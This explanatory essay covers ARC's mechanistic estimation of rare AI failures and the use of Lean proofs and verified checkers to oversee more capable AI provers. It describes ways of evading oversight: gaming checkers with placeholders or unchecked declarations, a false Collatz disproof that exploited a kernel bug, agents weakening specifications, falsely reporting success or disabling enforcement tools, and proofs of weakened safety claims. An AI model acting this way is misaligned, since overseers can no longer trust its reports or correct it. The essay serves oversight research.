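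ARC has no formal definition of the last condition. Roughly, a mechanistic estimator never assumes that the cases it hasn't examined resemble the ones it has. Mike Winer's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (2026) gives the example of estimating what share of the numbers below 2^30 have an even number of prime factors. If 530 out of 1,000 random numbers do, sampling gives an estimate of 53%. A mechanistic estimator that starts from 50%, with no known connection between different numbers, corrects only for the ones it checked, which gives 50.000003%. If the true share were 53%, there would have to be a reason, and ARC conjectures that a short explanation could supply it.

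Neyman gives an example of how such an explanation could help. Suppose a circuit with 100 input bits outputs 1 for 49% of inputs instead of the expected 50%, because only the first ten bits affect the output and 49% of their 1,024 settings produce a 1. With an explanation that identifies those bits, the estimator can run the 1,024 cases and get the exact answer. Sampling would need about 10,000 runs just to detect the difference from 50%.

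An explanation could satisfy the principle as stated so far by just containing the answer. ARC prevents this by requiring the estimator to answer randomly chosen questions about the same network, using one explanation for all of them.

### Failures too rare to appear in tests

Sampling fails for rare events. If it were always good enough, matching it by other means would have little practical use. If an AI system does something catastrophic on one request in a billion, a million test requests will almost certainly all look fine, but a widely used system may receive a billion requests in a day. Ordinary training has the same weakness, because it can't correct a failure that never occurs during training.

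Suppose a system causes a catastrophe only when three independent conditions all hold, each with probability one in a million. The probability of a catastrophe is then 10^-18, and measuring it directly would take about 10^18 samples. Neyman points out that someone who knows about the three conditions can estimate each probability with about a million samples and multiply the results.

ARC wants to use such estimates in training. A second AI system would judge whether an output is catastrophic, and training would reduce the estimated probability of catastrophic outputs, even if none had ever occurred. This still needs a judge that the system being trained can't fool, which is a separate problem.

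In May 2026, the interpretability company Goodfire published work by Aranguri and Pernice on predicting rare failures of language models with 30 times fewer trial runs. That reduction is useful, but it wouldn't make it practical to predict an event with probability 10^-18.

### Results for random networks

The strongest results so far are for multilayer perceptrons, plain networks in which every neuron in one layer feeds every neuron in the next. Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, give such networks random weights and estimate their average output over random inputs. Their method passes through the network once, keeping track of the whole distribution of values instead of any particular input:

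1. The inputs follow a Gaussian distribution, or bell curve. Each neuron in the first layer takes a weighted sum of them, which is also Gaussian, with a spread s that one can compute from the weights.
2. The neuron outputs this sum if it is positive and 0 otherwise. A formula gives the average output, about 0.4s.
3. Each neuron in the next layer adds up many such outputs, so its sum is nearly Gaussian. The method computes its average and spread, and its correlations with other neurons, from those of the layer before.
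4. To correct for the "nearly", the method also tracks higher-order cumulants. These are statistics that measure how far a distribution departs from a Gaussian.

Tracking cumulants up to order K makes the squared error shrink in proportion to 1/n^K as the width n grows. Wu and colleagues prove that, for a fixed number of layers, the best version of their method needs about n times less computation than sampling to reach the same error. The proof assumes that each neuron applies a polynomial to the weighted sum of its inputs and that the target squared error is at most about 1/n².

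They tested networks 256 neurons wide, using the rule in step 2 instead of a polynomial. Using the same number of arithmetic operations, the best versions of the method beat sampling by a factor of about 1,000 with two hidden layers and 10 to 100 with four. With eight layers, the method did worse than sampling once it tracked fourth-order cumulants, although the theory predicts that it would do better than sampling again on wider networks. The current code spends most of its running time on operations that hardly affect the arithmetic count, so the advantage in actual time is probably smaller.

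For rare events, the team estimated how often a value inside a four-layer network exceeds a threshold. With about as much computation as 5,695 samples require, the typical error was under 30% for probabilities of around two in a million. Sampling with the same amount of computation would nearly always produce no such event, so the estimate would be zero.

ARC has also developed competitive methods for other random problems. ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for expectations of random products*, for example, covers estimating the share of assignments that satisfy every clause of a random 3-SAT formula. In June 2026, Hilton, Christiano and Wu invited others to improve the estimates for random networks, with at least $100,000 in prizes (*Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge*).

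An overseer needs estimates for trained networks, where these methods have no such guarantee. Wu and colleagues used their estimates to train a small network to imitate a random one. This worked, but slightly less efficiently than ordinary training, possibly because the weights stop being random as training proceeds. In its post *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs*, ARC compares the result for random networks to the base case of a proof by induction, and expects the inductive step, handling what training adds, to be much harder.

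### Finding explanations for trained networks

*AlgZoo* gives an idea of how difficult this is. For a network with 32 parameters that finds the second largest of three numbers, ARC's estimate is about as efficient as sampling. The next network ARC studied closely has 432 parameters and does the same task on ten numbers with 95.3% accuracy. The researchers worked out roughly what five of its 16 hidden neurons compute, such as the largest number so far, and used what they learned to build a better network by hand. But they couldn't turn this understanding into a competitive estimate of the trained network's accuracy. ARC says doing so would be a major research breakthrough.

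In *Returning to ARC*, Christiano (2026) describes the programme as two bets. One is that every computational phenomenon has a good explanation, which he considers very likely. The other is that explaining what a network does is not much harder than training it, which he considers less than 50% likely. He gives ARC about a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before AI systems make its researchers' work obsolete.

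David Matolcsi, who has worked with ARC, raised several objections to its agenda in a series of posts. One is that explaining everything that matters in a large network is hugely ambitious. A researcher at ARC mostly agreed, but still thought the goal promising and wanted to test it on more concrete questions. Another objection is that a tiny probability of catastrophe could be too small to distinguish from the estimator's errors. The 2026 result on rare events partly addresses this, but only for random networks.

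A third objection is that a language model's behaviour depends on regularities in its training data, such as how often people ask for help with homework, and no mathematical argument can derive these. ARC had hoped to postpone this problem, but its researchers came to accept that no realistic application could avoid it. Winer now proposes learning about the data from samples while still analysing the network mechanistically. The reasoning is that training may have shaped the network's weights to fool its overseers, but nothing has shaped the world's statistics that way. ARC has done little concrete work on this so far.

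Even if a network has a good explanation, people might not be able to find it from the weights. Most cryptographers believe that a program can be scrambled so thoroughly that nobody with realistic computing power could learn more from its code than from its outputs. No analysis of the finished weights would work on a network scrambled this way. ARC therefore proposes running a second algorithm during training, which would record structure as it forms and build the explanation alongside the network. Neyman considers even a doubling of the training cost small compared with the benefit of avoiding catastrophe. The plan is at an early stage, and Winer admits that ARC doesn't yet fully understand any non-trivial problem of this type.

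### What the overseer gives up

A valid proof stays valid whatever anyone discovers later, but a further argument can reverse even a very confident estimate. Christiano and colleagues show this with the equation a³ + b³ = c³. If one treats the relevant events as independent, the probability that it has a solution in positive whole numbers comes out as 1, but it has none. A formula turns any solution into a larger one, and every large solution must come from a smaller one in this way. If there are no small solutions, there are therefore none at all, and the estimate drops from 1 to 0. The first estimate was wrong because it left out this connection between solutions.

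The same could happen with the three conditions for a catastrophe. If a common cause made them always occur together, the true probability would be 10^-6 instead of 10^-18. Tests could reveal an error that large, but not one that raised the probability from 10^-18 to 10^-12.

An overseer also has to be more careful about who supplies the arguments. A proof from an untrusted AI system is safe to accept if the overseer trusts the axioms, but with estimates, even valid arguments can mislead. Suppose A, B and C are each 1 or −1 and nothing more is known about them. The best estimate of their sum is then 0. A proof that A is 1 raises the estimate to 1. If B and C are both −1, the true sum is −1, so the proof has doubled the error from 1 to 2. Christiano and colleagues expect that someone who looks for misleading arguments will usually find them.

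ARC's preferred version of the matching sampling principle doesn't require the estimator to check that the explanation is true. Neyman argues that this is acceptable because the explanation would come from an algorithm that tracked the training, and the method would be accurate on average over training runs. That reasoning doesn't cover an explanation written by the system under examination. A version with checkable explanations is possible, but the estimator would need more computing time than Neyman thinks is practical.

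Estimators may have an advantage over theories in being able to trust themselves. ARC has remarked that Löb's theorem, which limits a theory's trust in its own proofs, doesn't seem to stop an estimator from trusting itself. For an estimator, self-trust could mean that its current estimate is also its best guess of what it will estimate after seeing more arguments. Suppose it has to estimate the sum of twenty digits that it hasn't computed. It starts with 20 × 4.5 = 90. If the first digit turns out to be 5, the estimate becomes 90.5, and so does its best guess of every later estimate, although the later estimates will probably differ.

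This is much weaker than a guarantee that the later estimates will be right. It is also hard to turn into a useful requirement, because a program could satisfy it by detecting questions about its own future estimates and answering with its present estimate.

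## What do AI-written proofs show about checking a stronger system?

AI-written proofs show that a fixed program can check the work of a far more capable prover, as long as people have stated the claim exactly. In 2026, AI systems proved theorems that mathematicians had pursued for decades. The kernel of the proof assistant Lean confirmed many of them, though it cannot find proofs itself. The prover and the kernel use the same axioms, so the prover's only advantage is that it is better at searching for proofs.

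### What the kernel does

In Lean, every expression has a type. The number 7 has the type "natural number". A mathematical statement is also a type, and its proofs are the expressions of that type. For example, a proof of "if A, then B" is a function that turns any proof of A into a proof of B. The kernel works out the type of a proposed proof and compares it with the statement. This sometimes requires computation, for instance to confirm that 2 + 2 and 4 are the same number.

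People and AI systems usually build these expressions with tactics, which are commands that run a program to write the expression for them. A bug in a tactic can't make a false theorem pass, because the kernel checks whatever the tactic produces. The overseer still has to trust the axioms, the kernel's own code and the formal statement of the theorem.

Lean's three standard axioms are that equivalent statements are equal, that one can choose an element from any nonempty type, and that related elements become equal in a quotient. Together with Lean's rules for forming types, they give a theory somewhat stronger than ZFC.

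A Lean file can compile without proving what it appears to prove. According to *AXLE* (Xin, Schneidman and colleagues, 2026), this is usually because the file contains `sorry`, a placeholder that Lean accepts in place of a proof, adds an axiom, or proves a weaker theorem than the one requested. The checking service that *AXLE* describes rejects all of these, usually in under a second. It is about 99 times faster than Comparator, a stricter tool that runs the kernel again on every declaration.

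AXLE skips the second run, so it can wrongly accept a file that uses Lean's programming features to insert a declaration the kernel never checked. Xin and colleagues consider this problem rare in AI-written proofs, but they warn that a model trained against a checker that accepted `sorry` would learn to game its reward. By the same reasoning, a model trained for long enough against AXLE might learn to insert unchecked declarations.

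### A false disproof of the Collatz conjecture

On 25 July 2026, Ramana Kumar published an invalid disproof of the Collatz conjecture, written with AI help and free of placeholders. Lean's kernel, the program that checks proofs, accepted it because it exploited a bug in how the kernel handles types defined through containers of themselves, such as a tree whose nodes hold lists of trees. The kernel replaces such a type with a simpler one, and in some cases this dropped part of the definition before the kernel had checked it. Three days later Kiran Gopinathan reduced the exploit to a short proof of "false", and the developers pushed a fix within an hour of the report. This account comes from Lean's creator, Leonardo de Moura, whom skybrian quotes in *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*.

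The false disproof also passed a week-old version of nanoda, an independent checker written in Rust, because that version had an unrelated bug. Kumar thinks the timing was a coincidence but can't rule out that the model had seen the report of nanoda's bug.

Using several checkers is a good defence against accidents, since two programs are unlikely to share a bug. It is less effective against a capable prover, which can look for one expression that exploits a different bug in each checker. Breitner (2026), in *Riemann con leche*, has not yet seen an AI agent try to exploit Lean without being asked to, but the number of bugs found in Lean's checkers rose sharply in 2026 as AI models became good at finding them.

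The safer solution is to prove that the checker is correct. Breitner first tried a checker that justified each of its steps in a simple version of set theory. It could handle a sizeable part of Mathlib, Lean's main mathematical library, but the bookkeeping made it too slow. He then supervised Claude in writing a checker called con-leche, along with a single general proof that covers everything it will ever accept. Like an invariant, this proof saves work by removing the need to justify each step of each run.

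According to *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026), the proof shows that any collection of theorems con-leche accepts has a model in set theory, so it can't contain a contradiction. This guarantee doesn't make con-leche slower. It checks all of Mathlib in about 100 seconds on eight threads, with 31% fewer instructions than the official kernel.

The proof assumes that the set theory is consistent. Some such assumption is unavoidable, because without one Lean would be proving its own consistency. The official kernel checked the proof, so a bug there could in principle have let a mistake through. The compiler that turns con-leche into a running program could also have bugs, so Breitner used AI to translate con-leche into Rust and to prove that the translation, con-ron, follows the same algorithm. To go unnoticed, a compiler bug would now have to affect two unrelated compilers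 in the same way.

### Seventeen million lines

The Riemann hypothesis, proposed in 1859, concerns where the zeta function, which encodes the prime numbers, equals zero. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof that he had found with Claude over several months. The proof was about 17 million lines of Lean in 175,187 files. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) reports that there was no paper because the written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages.

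The next day, the Lean and Mathlib communities certified the proof as correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). They used four criteria that the mathematician Kevin Buzzard had set out nine days earlier in Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026): the formal statement has the intended meaning, the code compiles, the code proves that exact statement, and the proof doesn't exploit a bug in Lean's kernel.

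The first criterion was easy to meet because Mathlib already contained a statement of the hypothesis that experts had vetted. In words, if zeta is zero at a complex number s, and s is neither 1 nor one of −2, −4, −6 and so on, then the real part of s is 1/2. (The zeta function has no value at 1, but functions in Lean need a value everywhere, so the statement excludes that point.)

*Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) gives the running times of the other checks. The exported proof is 61.6 gigabytes and contains about 1.5 million declarations. nanoda accepted it in 27 minutes and 42 seconds on 80 threads, and con-leche accepted it in 3 minutes and 15 seconds on 64. The proof uses only the three standard axioms. The versions of con-leche and con-ron that came with Lean declined to check the proof because they didn't support one type that it uses.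 A newer version of con-leche supports that type. Declining a valid proof wastes some time but can't lead the overseer to accept anything false.

An overseer who doubts axioms this strong can still accept the result if they believe the axioms are consistent. Mathematicians have long known that the Riemann hypothesis is equivalent to the claim that a certain program never halts, and if the axioms are consistent, they cannot prove a false claim of that kind.

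The kernel can check a proof that no one understands. OpenAI's October proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a central problem about how hard it is to find approximate solutions, also came with a Lean certificate. In *The Mathocalypse*, Aaronson (2026) quotes Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist who had worked on the problem for years, as saying that OpenAI's paper is impossible to read without AI help.

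### The same theorems in 76,000 lines

Volunteers began trying to shrink the Riemann proof almost at once. Jay (2026) recounts in *刚刚，黎曼猜想证明代码暴砍了99.5%！只剩7.6万行* that they found the final argument makes up only 6.6% of the code. The rest develops the mathematics that this argument needs. Deleting everything that the final theorems don't use would have saved at most about 8%, and the volunteers never got the trimmed version to compile.

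On 25 November Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, working with Claude, posted a complete rewrite of the proof. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, checked this compact edition and found that its five theorem statements, which cover the Riemann hypothesis and its generalisation to a family of related functions, are identical to the originals. Six proof-checking kernels accepted the proof in a five-hour run.

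| | Original | Compact edition |
|---|---|---|
| Lines | About 17 million | About 76,000 |
| Files | 175,187 | 794 |
| Build time | 21 hours on a large cloud machine | 1 to 2 hours on 12 cores, with Mathlib already built |
| Axioms | The standard three | The same three |

The build times come from Jay. They understate the saving, since the second machine was much smaller. They are also a poor measure of the kernel's work, because building includes running all the tactics; con-leche needed only minutes to check even the original. Lines of code are only a rough measure of proof length, because a single line can make the kernel run a long computation.

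Still, the first proof was more than 200 times longer than it had to be. Claude and the people working with it found a 76,000-line proof without adding any axioms to the theory. Nobody knows how close that is to the minimum, and a stronger theory might allow a shorter proof. But if an AI system says that a safety claim has no short proof in the overseer's theory, and its evidence is one very long proof, the overseer should ask it to keep looking before accepting a new axiom.

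A similar race followed OpenAI's October proof that Landau–Siegel zeros, a hypothetical irregularity in the distribution of primes, don't exist. By 5 November, Kevin Barreto, an undergraduate, had a three-page version, according to Quanta Magazine's *Transformation*. Barreto, who used AI models from OpenAI and Anthropic, had been trying to make the proof more elementary, and this made it shorter, even though the speedup theorems might suggest that simpler tools mean longer proofs.

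### Compression debt

According to Barlark's *AI Writes Math Proofs Twenty Times Longer Than Humans Do* (2026), an AI-written summary, a December 2026 study compared 192 main theorems by OpenAI's agents with the main theorems of 51 human-led projects and with 156,127 theorems from Mathlib. The study's central quantity, compression debt, is the extent to which a proof spells things out in full instead of splitting them into named lemmas that later work can use. For statements of similar length, the agents' proofs were about twenty times as long as the human ones.

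People and agents were both less likely to build on a theorem with a high debt. For theorems of a given length, agents and people chose ones with about the same debt. So the agents seem to use the library much as people do, but add much less reusable material to it. Later maintenance is unlikely to close the gap, since it shortens human proofs by only a few percent over several years.

Some of the difference may come from the choice of theorems. The agents were working on open research problems, and a short statement can be very hard to prove, so matching theorems by statement length doesn't correct for difficulty.

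*Lean Census* (2026) also finds that AI-written proofs are longer, but by much less. The median proof length is 22 to 49 tokens in AI-written libraries and 10 to 17 in human-written ones, though a median over a whole library mostly reflects small lemmas, not main theorems. AI-written proofs also contain several times as many inline claims, which are facts proved inside a larger proof, where other theorems can't refer to them.

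*Studying proof data with proof theory* (2026) estimates how much removing repetition could shorten each proof, and how much of that reduction its author achieved. Authors achieved 73% of the possible reduction in Mathlib and 61% in human research code. The percentage is lower for OpenAI's proofs than for Mathlib's. Automated tactics, which produce repetitive output, explain part of this gap, but it remains among proofs that don't use them.

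In first-order logic, removing every lemma from a proof can make it longer by a tower of exponentials, so well-chosen lemmas can shorten a proof as much as a new axiom can. Proof shortening can also be partly automated. In *Par for the Proof* (2026), a language model proposes shorter versions of an existing proof, and Lean measures the length of each version and the computation needed to check it.

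Excess length adds little time for a kernel that checks 17 million lines in minutes. It matters more to an overseer who wants to know why a theorem is true, or who has to rely on the proof again after the system changes.

### Verified checkers for untrusted solvers

Security engineers often use automatic solvers to show that no attack on a system exists. The solver gets a logical formula that describes a successful attack and reports whether any assignment of values satisfies it. Anyone can check a satisfying assignment, but an answer of "unsatisfiable" alone gives people nothing to check, and bugs have caused solvers to give that answer wrongly.

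The solver can be required to supply a certificate with its answer. Take four clauses about two true-or-false variables:

1. x or y
2. x or not y
3. not x or y
4. not x or not y

The certificate adds two more lines, each with a hint that lists the clauses to use:

5. x (hint: 1, 2). If x were false, clause 1 would make y true, and clause 2 would fail.
6. Contradiction (hint: 5, 3, 4). Since x is true, clause 3 makes y true, and clause 4 fails.

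With the hints, the checker doesn't have to search, so it can be simple enough to verify. Philipp (2026), in *Zero-Trust Formal Methods*, had AI agents build such checkers for several kinds of solver. The agents wrote all the code and proofs, and no human reviewed either. A person decided what to build and reviewed the specifications, which define when a checker is correct.

For most certificate formats, the agents made two checkers. They wrote the first in the proof assistant Isabelle, with a proof that it accepts only correct answers. The second is a faster Rust program, verified with a tool called Verus against a line-by-line copy of the Isabelle specification. Reviewers and tests compared the copy with the original, but nobody proved that they match.

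Verus relies on a solver, z3, so Philipp also had the new checkers certify z3's answers. They certified its answers to all 3,726 queries from 20 software packages, including the queries that Verus had used to verify the checkers. Both checkers for another type of solver accepted 15,662 proofs. The project also found bugs that could cause wrong results in five solvers and three existing proof checkers.

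The verification adds little or nothing to running time. For ordinary true-or-false formulas, the verified checker is as fast as the fastest unverified one on a single thread and faster on eight threads. The precautions around the agents add more overhead. Philipp assumes that an agent may weaken a specification, insert an unproved assumption or falsely report success. Specifications are therefore frozen after review, and the system blocks agents from editing them. A separate agent repeats every check from a clean start.

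In tests with planted defects, the verified checkers stopped every attack, but the tools enforcing these rules missed six until Philipp fixed the tools. The tools also run under the agents' own user account, so an agent that tried to disable them might succeed.

A proof guarantees only what its specification covers. In one test, Philipp swapped the two commands that end the checker program, so that it printed "verified" whenever it rejected a certificate. The altered checker still passed verification, because the specification covered its decision but not the message it printed. Philipp then extended the specification to cover the choice of message.

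### Saying what "behaves well" means

The kernel doesn't check whether a formal statement means what people intend. Buzzard gives an example that looks like Fermat's Last Theorem: for all natural numbers a, b, c and n with n at least 3, a^n + b^n ≠ c^n. In Lean the natural numbers include 0, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so the statement is false. This mistake is harmless because no proof of the statement will pass. Mistakes that make a statement weaker than intended are dangerous, because the proof then passes and nothing looks wrong.

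Weaker statements are common. Of the 290 theorems that OpenAI released with Lean code in October, about 38 came with code that doesn't state the paper's main theorem, though OpenAI never claimed that it did. For one conjecture in algebra, open since 1960, the code proves only a corollary from the paper. The written argument can also differ from the formal one. Torres describes a paper by Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen showing that the Lean proof released with OpenAI's Navier–Stokes result doesn't match the written proof.

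A formal statement can also be too long to inspect easily. The AI company Axiom's proof of the classification of finite simple groups, which lists the basic building blocks of all finite groups, depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions. Buzzard had met nobody who claimed to have checked the hardest definitions, and he considers the proof itself the best evidence that the definitions are right. That is reasonable here because the theorem is that the list is complete, so a mistake in the definition of a group on the list would normally make the theorem false.

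A safety claim offers less of this protection. Suppose an overseer asks for a proof that an agent never issues a delete command for a file outside its own folder, whatever the user types. The agent could satisfy this and still destroy such a file by overwriting it with an empty one, or by deleting it through a link inside the folder that points outside. If the claim covers only requests that pass a filter, and the filter rejects everything, the claim is true of any agent. An AI system that is rewarded for producing a proof has a reason to prefer statements like these.

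Testing a statement can expose some of these gaps. Philipp's reviewing agents look for cases that a specification should exclude but doesn't, and each case they find becomes a permanent test. Another method is to remove a condition and see what changes. Artificial Wasteland's *The Twenty Lines* does this for the generalised Riemann hypothesis. Two of the statements cover only zeros whose real part is strictly greater than 0. Without "strictly", they would be false, because some of the functions have zeros whose real part is exactly 0. The overseer could test the file claim in a similar way, by writing a deliberately harmful agent and checking that the statement rules it out.

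Such tests need a statement to start from, and nobody has one that covers what people mean by "the agent is honest" or "the agent doesn't manipulate its user". The Riemann hypothesis could be stated in one line in Mathlib because mathematicians had already agreed on what every word in it means. So far, proofs about AI systems have dealt with claims that are easy to make exact, such as that a network finds the largest of four numbers, or that a change to an interpreter leaves existing programs working.

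Better tools are making it easier to state claims about the networks themselves. A timeline on Lean's website lists the 2026 release of TorchLean, which connects Lean to PyTorch, a library for building and training neural networks. This kind of connection lets a theorem refer to a network's actual calculations, but someone still has to write down which outputs count as good behaviour.
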